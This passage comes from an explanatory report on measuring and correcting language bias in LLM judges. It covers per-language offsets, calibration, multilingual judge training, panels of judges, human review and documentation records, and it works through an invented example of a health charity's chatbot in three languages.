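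The evidence for keeping the rubric in English is better when a team trains its own judge. In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026) trained judges on Spanish and Basque answers. The scores from judges trained and tested with English rubrics correlated at 0.73 with the reference scores, compared with 0.56 for judges trained on fully translated material. On a second dataset, which was built differently, the rubric's language had little effect on the correlation.

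### Adjusting scores by language

A per-language offset is the difference between a language's average score and the average across all languages, measured on the same responses. Subtracting it from every score in that language puts the languages on a common level. In this invented example, a reward model scores four responses in English and Hindi:

| Response | English, raw | Hindi, raw | English, corrected | Hindi, corrected |
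|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | 1 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| B | −1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Average | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The overall average is 1.5, so the offsets are −1.5 for English and +1.5 for Hindi. If a filter accepts scores above 1.5, it passes one English response and three Hindi ones before the correction, and two of each afterwards. With a stricter threshold of 4, however, the filter still passes response D in English and nothing in Hindi after the correction, because the English scores are more spread out.

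Zhou and colleagues tested this correction on their four reward models. The gap in acceptance rates between the most and least accepted languages fell from 33.4 to 11.6 points on average. The mean reduction across the 16 combinations of model and category was 60.9%. The remaining gap comes from differences in spread and in the scores of single responses. Zhou and colleagues seem to have calculated the offsets from the same responses they used for testing, so the remaining gap would probably be larger on new responses. The method also requires identifying the language of each response, which is unreliable for mixed-language text.

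Offsets need parallel responses but no human labels. If a team calculated them from ordinary traffic instead, and the model's Hindi answers really were worse, the correction would raise the Hindi scores and hide the problem. Even with parallel responses, an offset measured only on bad answers, as in this test, may not suit good ones.

### Calibrating confidence by group

CaLLM, a method from *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026), corrects a pairwise judge's confidence separately for many groups of answer pairs. Suppose a judge gives the longer answer 80% confidence in 200 pairs, but people prefer it in only 120. When the two answers are similar in length, the judge's 80% confidence is accurate. A single correction for all pairs would leave the judge overconfident about longer answers and make it underconfident about the other pairs. CaLLM would lower the confidence to about 60% for the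 first group and leave the second unchanged.

The method has four steps:

1. The judge compares two answers and states its confidence that the first is better.
2. An embedding model converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its content and style. CaLLM subtracts one list from the other and compresses the result.
3. An algorithm called MCGrad uses pairs with human labels to find groups in which the judge's confidence is systematically too high or too low. It searches the compressed numbers and the judge's confidence, so nobody has to name the groups in advance.
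4. MCGrad corrects the confidence. If the corrected value is on the other side of 50%, the judge's verdict changes too.

The researchers tested CaLLM on five datasets with between 709 and about 74,000 comparisons, using Meta's open-weight Muse-Glimmer-30B as the main judge. They calibrated on four fifths of each dataset and tested on the remaining fifth, rotating which fifth they held out. The median calibration error fell by 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for the judge's own model family. Adding which answer was longer as an input to the algorithm cut the remaining length error by about a third. On the largest dataset, which has safety-related prompts, accuracy rose from 63% to 69%.

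CaLLM needs many labels. The remaining position error was nearly five times as large on MT-Bench, the smallest dataset, as on the largest dataset, though part of that difference is noise from the small test sample.

The researchers warn that CaLLM may not protect groups that are absent from the calibration data, or whose errors the embedding doesn't capture. Both could easily be true of a low-resource language. If nearly all the labelled pairs are in English, the algorithm may carry over a correction that is wrong for Swahili. The researchers measured bias by position, length and model family, so the experiments don't show how well CaLLM corrects bias by language. When both answers are in the same language, correcting a pairwise judge can't remove a shift that affects both equally.

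### Training a multilingual judge

*Cross-Lingual Auto Evaluation for Assessing Multilingual LLMs* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) introduces Hercule, a set of judges for Bengali, German, French, Hindi, Telugu and Urdu. Hercule reads the question and answer in the original language but uses an English rubric and reference answer, which are easier to find. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 100,000 machine-translated examples per language. They also built a test set, RECON, with 500 prompts and answers that GPT-4o wrote to deserve a particular score from 1 to 5.

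Hercule's average kappa with these intended scores was 0.73, compared with 0.64 for GPT-4o as judge. Without reference answers, Hercule's kappa fell to about 0.66. In a more realistic test, native speakers rated 100 ordinary model answers in each language. Hercule's scores correlated with theirs more strongly than GPT-4o's did in Telugu (0.74 to 0.62) and Urdu (0.78 to 0.67), but less strongly in Hindi (0.53 to 0.61). Its lead in Bengali (0.42 to 0.37) is too small to be reliable with 100 answers.

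Training in one language also helped in others, but it helped little in Telugu, where help was most needed. Judges trained on the other five languages had kappas of 0.56 to 0.62 in Telugu, about the same as GPT-4o's 0.61. Even the judge trained on Telugu was limited, because Llama splits Telugu into so many tokens that about a fifth of the examples exceeded the length limit. When Hercule still made errors, it also tended to give scores that were too high.

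Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *M-Prometheus*, questioned the use of translated training data. They trained judges on existing English data, examples of translation grading, and new examples that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote directly in French, Portuguese, Greek, Chinese and Hindi. Their largest judge, with 14 billion parameters, chose the right answer 77% of the time on MM-Eval, a test written mostly by native speakers in 18 languages, compared with 72% for GPT-4o. On M-RewardBench, which is translated from English, GPT-4o scored 86% and their judge scored 80%.

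Training a smaller model on newly written examples gave better results than training it on translated ones on MM-Eval (64.8% versus 62.8%) and on judging literary translation, but worse on M-RewardBench. Pombal and colleagues suspect that translated data worked for Hercule because the test was translated too. The starting model made a larger difference than the training data. Replacing Mistral with Qwen raised accuracy on M-RewardBench by nearly 14 points.

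Training a judge for multilingual evaluation didn't stop it from scoring some languages more generously than others. In Zhou and colleagues' results, M-Prometheus, which had this training, gave the same responses an average score of 3.18 in Hindi and 2.50 in Italian. That 0.68 gap was the largest among the four prompted judges whose scores they averaged, even though the other three had no special training for multilingual judging.

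Zubiaga and colleagues asked when a small trained judge can match a large closed model. They translated Hercule's English source data into Spanish and Basque and trained several judges on all three languages. The most successful small one started from Latxa, a version of Llama adapted to Basque. They tested the judges on RECON, whose answers came from the same kind of recipe as the training data, and on FLASK, a set of human ratings collected in a different way. The table gives correlations with the reference scores:

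| Judge | RECON, English | RECON, Spanish | RECON, Basque | FLASK, English | FLASK, Spanish | FLASK, Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latxa 8B, trained as a judge | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Latxa 70B, no judge training | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Latxa 70B, trained as a judge | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

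On RECON, the small judge matched GPT-5.2 in English and Spanish and beat it in Basque. This result is uncertain because elsewhere the paper reports lower correlations for what appears to be the same judge, 0.72 in Spanish and 0.74 in Basque. Those figures would put it behind GPT-5.2 in Spanish and only slightly ahead in Basque.

On FLASK, GPT-5.2 was far better in every language. Training made the 70B model worse on FLASK, as it gave the top score more often after each round. FLASK's ratings are for the English originals, so translation errors may have lowered the Spanish and Basque correlations, but the 70B model also got worse in English. A small trained judge is therefore a good option for the kind of text it was trained on, but a risky one for other text.

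For a low-resource language, starting from a model that knows the language seems more useful than translating the training data. In Basque, Latxa trained on English examples had a correlation of 0.76, compared with 0.72 for ordinary Llama trained on Basque examples.

### Combining several judges

A panel takes a majority vote or averages the scores of several judges. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 90% of the time. If each is still right 80% of the time overall, but they all make the same mistake on 15% of responses and are independent on the rest, the majority is right only 84% of the time. Weak judges gain little even when their errors are independent. If three such judges are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right 57% of the time.

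Panels of LLM judges should help most with biases that differ from judge to judge, such as a preference for their own answers. They help less with language bias, because judges tend to be generous to the same languages. For the four prompted judges in Zhou and colleagues' study, the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring languages averaged 0.59 points. Averaging the judges' scores reduces the gap only to 0.51. If their language biases had been unrelated, averaging would have roughly halved it.

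A panel should at least include models from different developers. In the prompting study, changing the prompting strategy shifted the two Qwen judges' average scores similarly (correlation 0.82), while Gemma's correlations with the other three judges were close to zero or slightly negative. These correlations measure how judges respond to prompts, not whether they make the same mistakes, but they suggest that a second Qwen model would add less than a model from a different family.

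### Sending uncertain items to people

Teams with some budget for human review can spend it on the verdicts most likely to be wrong. Common warning signs are low stated confidence, disagreement within a panel, and a verdict that changes when the judge repeats the task or receives the answers in the opposite order.

Zhou and colleagues found that languages with more varied judgements tended to have higher scores. This gives this approach some indirect support, since it would direct more review to the languages with inflated scores. The link was much weaker for individual responses, with correlations of 0.19 and 0.24 for the two judges tested, so variation is a poor guide to which responses have inflated scores.

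The greater danger is a judge that is confident and wrong. In this invented example, a team reviews every verdict with less than 70% confidence, and the reviewers correct all the errors they see:

| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors before review | 100 | 300 |
| Verdicts sent to people | 200 | 200 |
| Errors corrected | 70 | 80 |
| Errors left | 30 | 220 |

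The judge started with three times as many errors in Swahili as in English and ended with seven times as many. Reviewers checked the same amount in both languages, but the judge made most of its Swahili errors with high confidence, so reviewers never saw them.

A small random sample of the confident verdicts would reveal the problem. Among the 800 Swahili verdicts that skipped review, 220 are wrong, so a sample of 50 should contain about 14 errors. An English sample of the same size should contain about two. The team could then set a higher confidence threshold for Swahili or have people review all the Swahili verdicts.

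### Comparing the remedies

Teams can combine these methods, but they should choose the judge and prompt first. An offset or confidence threshold measured with one prompt may be badly wrong with another, as Aya's two-point drop in Yorùbá shows.

| Remedy | Labels needed | Bias addressed | Bias left |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt | Enough human labels to test it with each judge and language | Errors caused by the instructions | Errors from poor knowledge of the language |
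| Per-language offset | No human labels, but the same responses in every language | A constant shift in a language's scores | Differences in spread and in single responses |
| CaLLM | Hundreds or thousands of human comparisons | Misplaced confidence in groups it can identify | Groups missing from the labels |
| Multilingual training | Many scored examples, which a model can write, and human labels for testing | Poor grading of familiar kinds of text | Errors on new kinds of text, and uneven generosity |
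| Panel | Enough human labels to check for shared errors | Biases that differ between judges | Biases the judges share |
| Human review | New labels for as long as the judge is in use | Errors the judge is unsure about | Confident errors, unless people also check a random sample |

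## How should a judge's biases be documented?

A team that has measured its judge's errors still has to report them and say which languages it left out. Few studies do this fully. Doğruöz and colleagues searched titles and abstracts in the November 2025 version of the ACL Anthology, a large archive of research on language technology. They found 650 papers that mentioned both a language model and a judge or evaluator. Of these, 49 also used a term such as "low-resource" or "multilingual", and 33 of the 49 used an LLM as a judge. The search probably missed some relevant papers, since a paper about Nepali may use no such term.

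Of the 33 papers, 23 compared the judge with human labels or an answer key in at least one language. Two checked only whether the judge was consistent, and eight reported no evaluation of it. Ten papers used GPT models as their only judge.

### Checked in English, used elsewhere

Doğruöz and colleagues conclude that researchers still validate judges mostly in English only. Their own paper-by-paper table gives a milder picture of the 23 papers that made a comparison:

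| Languages in which the researchers checked the judge | Papers |
|---|---|
| All the languages they used it in | 15 |
| Some of them | 3 |
| English only | 2 |
| Not stated | 3 |

Still, only 15 of the 33 papers checked the judge in every language, and some of those published one figure for all languages together. For example, Dinh and colleagues reported a single correlation of 0.948 between the judge and expert graders for exam answers in English and German, so a weaker result in German could go unnoticed.

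One of the two English-only cases is a study by Ellinger and Groh. They used GPT-4.1 to judge how models interpret ambiguous references in English, Arabic, French, Chinese and Russian. In English, the judge agreed with people on 98% of classifications. Nobody checked whether this figure holds for the other languages, though readers may assume it does. Researchers often check judges in English because the human labels already exist, but English is also the language in which a judge is least likely to fail.

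Results from one language may not even show which judge to use in another. In a study by Cruz Blandón and colleagues, a GPT-4o model was the most accurate judge in English, with Qwen and Llama models 6 to 8 points behind, but Qwen was the best in the other European languages.

Thakur and colleagues treated GPT-4o's preferences as the correct answers in 18 languages, including Telugu, Swahili and Yorùbá, and trained a cheaper model to imitate them. The cheaper model's rankings closely matched GPT-4o's, with a Kendall's tau of 0.909, but if GPT-4o misjudges Yorùbá answers, the cheaper model has learned to misjudge them too.

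### The four recommendations

Doğruöz and colleagues' first recommendation is to validate the judge in every language where it will be used. They add that self-preference is harder to avoid in small languages, because if only two or three models can write a language at all, the judge will often be grading its own output or that of a closely related model.

They also recommend human evaluation of at least a small subset in each low-resource language, a description of the annotators and a statistical estimate of the uncertainty.

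The third recommendation is to check whether an older metric would work as well. One such metric, chrF, compares the sequences of characters in a text with those in a reference. It is crude, but it can catch text in the wrong variety of a language, which a judge might overlook. Doğruöz and colleagues would use an LLM judge only where no existing metric is at least as good. A team needs human labels to apply that rule, because it has to know how well the metric and the judge each agree with people.

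Finally, they ask researchers to consider more than language. A judge can handle Telugu grammar well but make mistakes about Telugu customs, or handle everyday Romanian but fail on medical Romanian. A single result for each language would hide these differences.

### The checklist

Their paper ends with a checklist for authors and reviewers. Four screening questions establish whether a study used an LLM to evaluate model output or to annotate other text, and whether evaluating or improving LLM judges was one of its main contributions. Anyone who answers yes to any of them continues to the 11 items below. The right-hand column suggests what a useful answer would contain and isn't part of the checklist.

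| Item, shortened | A useful answer |
|---|---|
| Would a metric without an LLM work as well? | Both methods' agreement with people |
| What are the real-world relevance and risks? | What happens when the judge is wrong |
| Did you report several judges or an ensemble? | Separate results for each judge |
| Which languages, and how well-resourced are they? | A full list, with the measure of resources |
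| Did you validate the judge in each language, and does the paper name those you didn't? | Error counts, or "not checked" |
| Did you test the model's general ability in each language? | Scores on another task, as supporting evidence only |
| Did you give confidence estimates for each language? | An interval and the number of labels |
| Did people evaluate at least a subset in each language? | How the team chose the subset |
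| Did you allow for disagreement and bias among people? | Agreement before the annotators settled their differences |
| How did you select the annotators? | Language skills, expertise, pay and conflicts of interest |
| Did you consider representativeness beyond language? | Separate figures for groups that differ in taste |

The checklist would have exposed most of the gaps in the survey, but many of its items allow a bare "yes". A team that compared 20 Yorùbá verdicts with human labels and found 60% agreement could truthfully answer that it had validated the judge in Yorùbá. The checklist also has no items for the prompt, model version or settings, which another team would need to repeat the study.

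### What Fiedler and Google add

For the statistics, Fiedler recommends that a report state whether each score is raw or corrected, which method produced the correction, how many labels that method used and whether the same ones were used for several models. The report should give sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with intervals, and the difference in J for any comparison. It should also explain whether each interval reflects the choice of test items, the choice of calibration items, repeated runs of the judge or a mixture. If J is low or varies between models, Fiedler advises authors to weaken the claim instead of picking the correction with the most favourable result.

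The raw score is worth publishing beside the corrected one, along with the four counts from the two-by-two table for each model and language. Readers can calculate sensitivity, specificity, J, kappa and their intervals from those counts.

Google's guidance of October 2026 is aimed at businesses. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, describes its three parts:

1. Run the judge several times on the same output. Large swings in the score suggest that the rubric is too vague.
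2. Compare the judge with human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance.
3. Use several judges. One option is a separate judge for each criterion, so that polished writing doesn't raise the score for accuracy. Another is to run at least two models on the same output and compare their scores.

The second part is the most valuable, though kappa depends on the proportion of good to bad items, so a team should publish the error counts too. The third needs more caution. Google suggests that comparing models can reveal a decline in quality without immediate human review, but models that share an error will agree about it. Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. None of the three parts, as Lagonsin describes them, concerns language, so a business could follow all three in English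 and then use the judge in Swahili.

### What a full record contains

A judge is a model together with its prompt, settings and threshold, and changing any of them can change its verdicts. In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) reports that a model's ranking of haiku, based on pairwise comparisons, changed considerably when only the prompt template changed. The record should therefore include the full prompt and the language it is written in.

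A judge's settings need to be documented with the same care. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how sensitive judges are to wording, ran 24 of its 25 judges at temperature zero, the setting that makes output least random. Claude Opus 4.7 didn't accept a temperature setting, so it ran at the provider's default. *JudgeSense* recorded this on every call, so readers can see that Claude Opus 4.7's results aren't strictly comparable with the others.

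The record should also include who labelled the calibration set, how well they agreed and whether they could see the judge's verdicts. It should give error counts for each language and type of text, and the direction of any bias. Reporting that the judge is 80% accurate in Swahili is much less useful than reporting that it accepts too many wrong answers in Swahili, because readers need the direction of the bias to know which way to adjust their expectations.

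The record should also list what wasn't measured. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) has a table of quantities it specified but didn't measure, with a reason for each. Results by language are in the table because all the test items were in English. A list like this takes a few minutes to write and prevents readers from mistaking an untested language for one where the judge did well.

Finally, the record needs a date and a list of changes that require a new check, such as a new model version, prompt or threshold. If the system under test or its users change, the team also needs new labels.

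### An invented record for three languages

In this example, a health charity runs a chatbot in English, Swahili and Yorùbá and uses an LLM judge to estimate how many of its answers are correct.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Monthly estimate of the share of correct answers; not for blocking individual answers |
| Judge | Model J-2, version string j-2-0901, through its developer's own service |
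| Prompt | Version 4, in English, with an English reference answer; full text attached |
| Settings | Temperature 0, one run per answer |
| Threshold | Rating from 1 to 5; a 4 or 5 counts as correct |
| Annotators | Two Kenyan nurses per language, fluent in it, who didn't see the judge's verdicts; a third settled disagreements |
| Calibration set | 200 random answers in English and 200 in Swahili, separate from the test set |
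| Direction of bias | Too lenient in both languages, most of all on Swahili answers about medicines |
| Not tested | Yorùbá, answers that mix languages, effects of length and formatting |
| Date of check | November 2026 |
| New check | After any change to the judge's version string, prompt, settings or threshold, or to the chatbot; otherwise after six months |

The second part of the record gives the results by language, with 95% intervals in brackets. The corrected scores were computed with PPI++, using each language's own labels and a test set of 1,000 answers per language.

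| | English | Swahili | Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers rejected, symptoms | 4 of 92 | 7 of 70 | Not checked |
| Correct answers rejected, medicines | 3 of 48 | 4 of 40 | Not checked |
| Wrong answers accepted, symptoms | 5 of 38 | 15 of 52 | Not checked |
| Wrong answers accepted, medicines | 4 of 22 | 21 of 38 | Not checked |
| Agreement between the two nurses | 91%, kappa 0.79 | 88%, kappa 0.76 | Not checked |
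| Sensitivity | 95% (90–98) | 90% (83–94) | Unknown |
| Specificity | 85% (74–92) | 60% (50–70) | Unknown |
| J | 0.80 (0.70–0.90) | 0.50 (0.38–0.62) | Unknown |
| Raw score | 72% | 69% | 74% |
| Corrected score | 71% (66–75) | 56% (50–62) | None |

From the raw scores alone, the charity might announce that its chatbot answers 72% of health questions correctly and does best in Yorùbá. The record supports a different statement:

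> We estimate that 71% of the chatbot's English answers were correct (95% interval 66 to 75%), and 56% of its Swahili answers (50 to 62%). The judge accepted 74% of the Yorùbá answers, but we have not compared its Yorùbá judgments with human labels, so we cannot estimate how many of those answers were correct.

The gap between English and Swahili is 3 points on the raw scores but about 15 points after correction, with an interval of 8 to 22. A charity that looked only at the raw scores would probably see no reason to work on the Swahili version.

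The raw Yorùbá score of 74% could correspond to very different true scores. The true score would be 74% if the judge's error rates were the same as in English, and 68% if they were the same as in Swahili. If the judge still accepted 90% of correct answers but rejected only 40% of wrong ones, the true score would be 47%. The charity has no evidence for choosing between these figures, so it should leave Yorùbá out of any overall average.

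### Model cards, data statements and official guidance

Two older kinds of document cover parts of this record. In 2019, Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that accompany a trained model and describe its intended uses and its performance across groups and conditions. In 2018, Bender and Friedman proposed data statements, which describe the people behind a dataset, including the variety of language they use and who annotated the data.

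A judge record has to connect the information in a model card with the information in a data statement. J-2's developer couldn't include the charity's error rates in a model card, because the charity chose the prompt and the threshold. A data statement could describe the nurses and their Swahili, but not how often the judge disagreed with them. The record goes out of date whenever the judge or the material changes.

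The closest equivalent for judges is the set of templates in *LLJ Cards* (2026). One card covers the judging pipeline, including the models, the final prompts, the scoring function and whether the judge works alone, in an ensemble or alongside people. It is meant to prevent vague descriptions such as "ChatGPT" with no version. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) similarly recommends reporting a judge's reliability for its intended configuration and tasks, and stating any gaps in coverage.

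Governments have also begun to publish guidance. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released draft voluntary practices for automated benchmarks, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on that draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network's ten members include all the participants in the ten-language safety exercise described earlier.

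The network advises evaluators to compare judges with people on a representative sample, check the judges for bias and calibration, and report uncertainty. It also recommends keeping the judge's full logs, model version, provider, prompt templates and settings. This advice covers much of the record above, but it doesn't require a separate human sample for each language. The guidance is mainly for capability tests and excludes safeguard tests, so it doesn't formally apply to exercises like the network's own multilingual safety tests.

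### Is the record worth the effort?

Collecting human labels in each language may be too expensive for a small charity, especially if few nurses speak the language. In the invented example, two nurses each labelled 200 answers in each of two languages, for a total of 800 judgements. At three minutes each, that is 40 hours of work, plus time for settling disagreements. Adding Yorùbá would take another 20 hours.

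But only part of the record depends on human labels. The version, prompt, settings, threshold and list of untested languages cost almost nothing to record. Labels can also be better value than additional judges. A project at the National University of Singapore, described in AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, used five human-annotated datasets to model each judge's error rates. This reduced the largest error in its estimates to 1.2%, half that of the best ensemble of 14 models. But five datasets can contain many labels, and a charity starting in a new language may have none.

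Small samples are a more serious problem. Suppose the charity could afford only 50 Yorùbá labels, and 15 of those answers were wrong. If the judge rejected 13 of the 15, the 95% interval for its specificity would be 62 to 96%, which is too wide to show that it works well. If it rejected only 3, the interval would be 7 to 45%, far below the English figure of 85%. So a small sample can reveal a very bad judge, even though it can't show that a judge is good. The charity should publish the counts in both cases, so that another group using the same judge on similar answers could later add its own labels.

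Providers can change hosted models without telling users. The *JudgeSense* researchers stored the model name that the provider returned with every call so that they could spot a change afterwards, but this works only if the name changes too. The network warns that a provider may also alter a model's context length or numerical precision, and that such changes are hard to detect from average scores. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* left precision and version out of its measurements because most providers don't disclose them.

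Running an open-weight judge locally gives more control, but the network considers faulty configuration a particular risk there. In either case, the best safeguard is to rerun the judge regularly on fixed labelled items, as described earlier. Small differences between runs don't necessarily mean the model has changed, because its output can vary even at temperature zero.

The last objection is that teams may fill in a record and then ignore it. The charity could attach both tables to its annual report and still put "72% correct" in the headline. A form can't prevent this, but a publisher or reviewer can refuse any score for a language marked "not checked" unless the text labels the score as raw and unvalidated. Publishing error rates also lets outsiders find problems. For example, the MLCommons evaluator's reported false alarm rate was incompatible with its own benchmark results.
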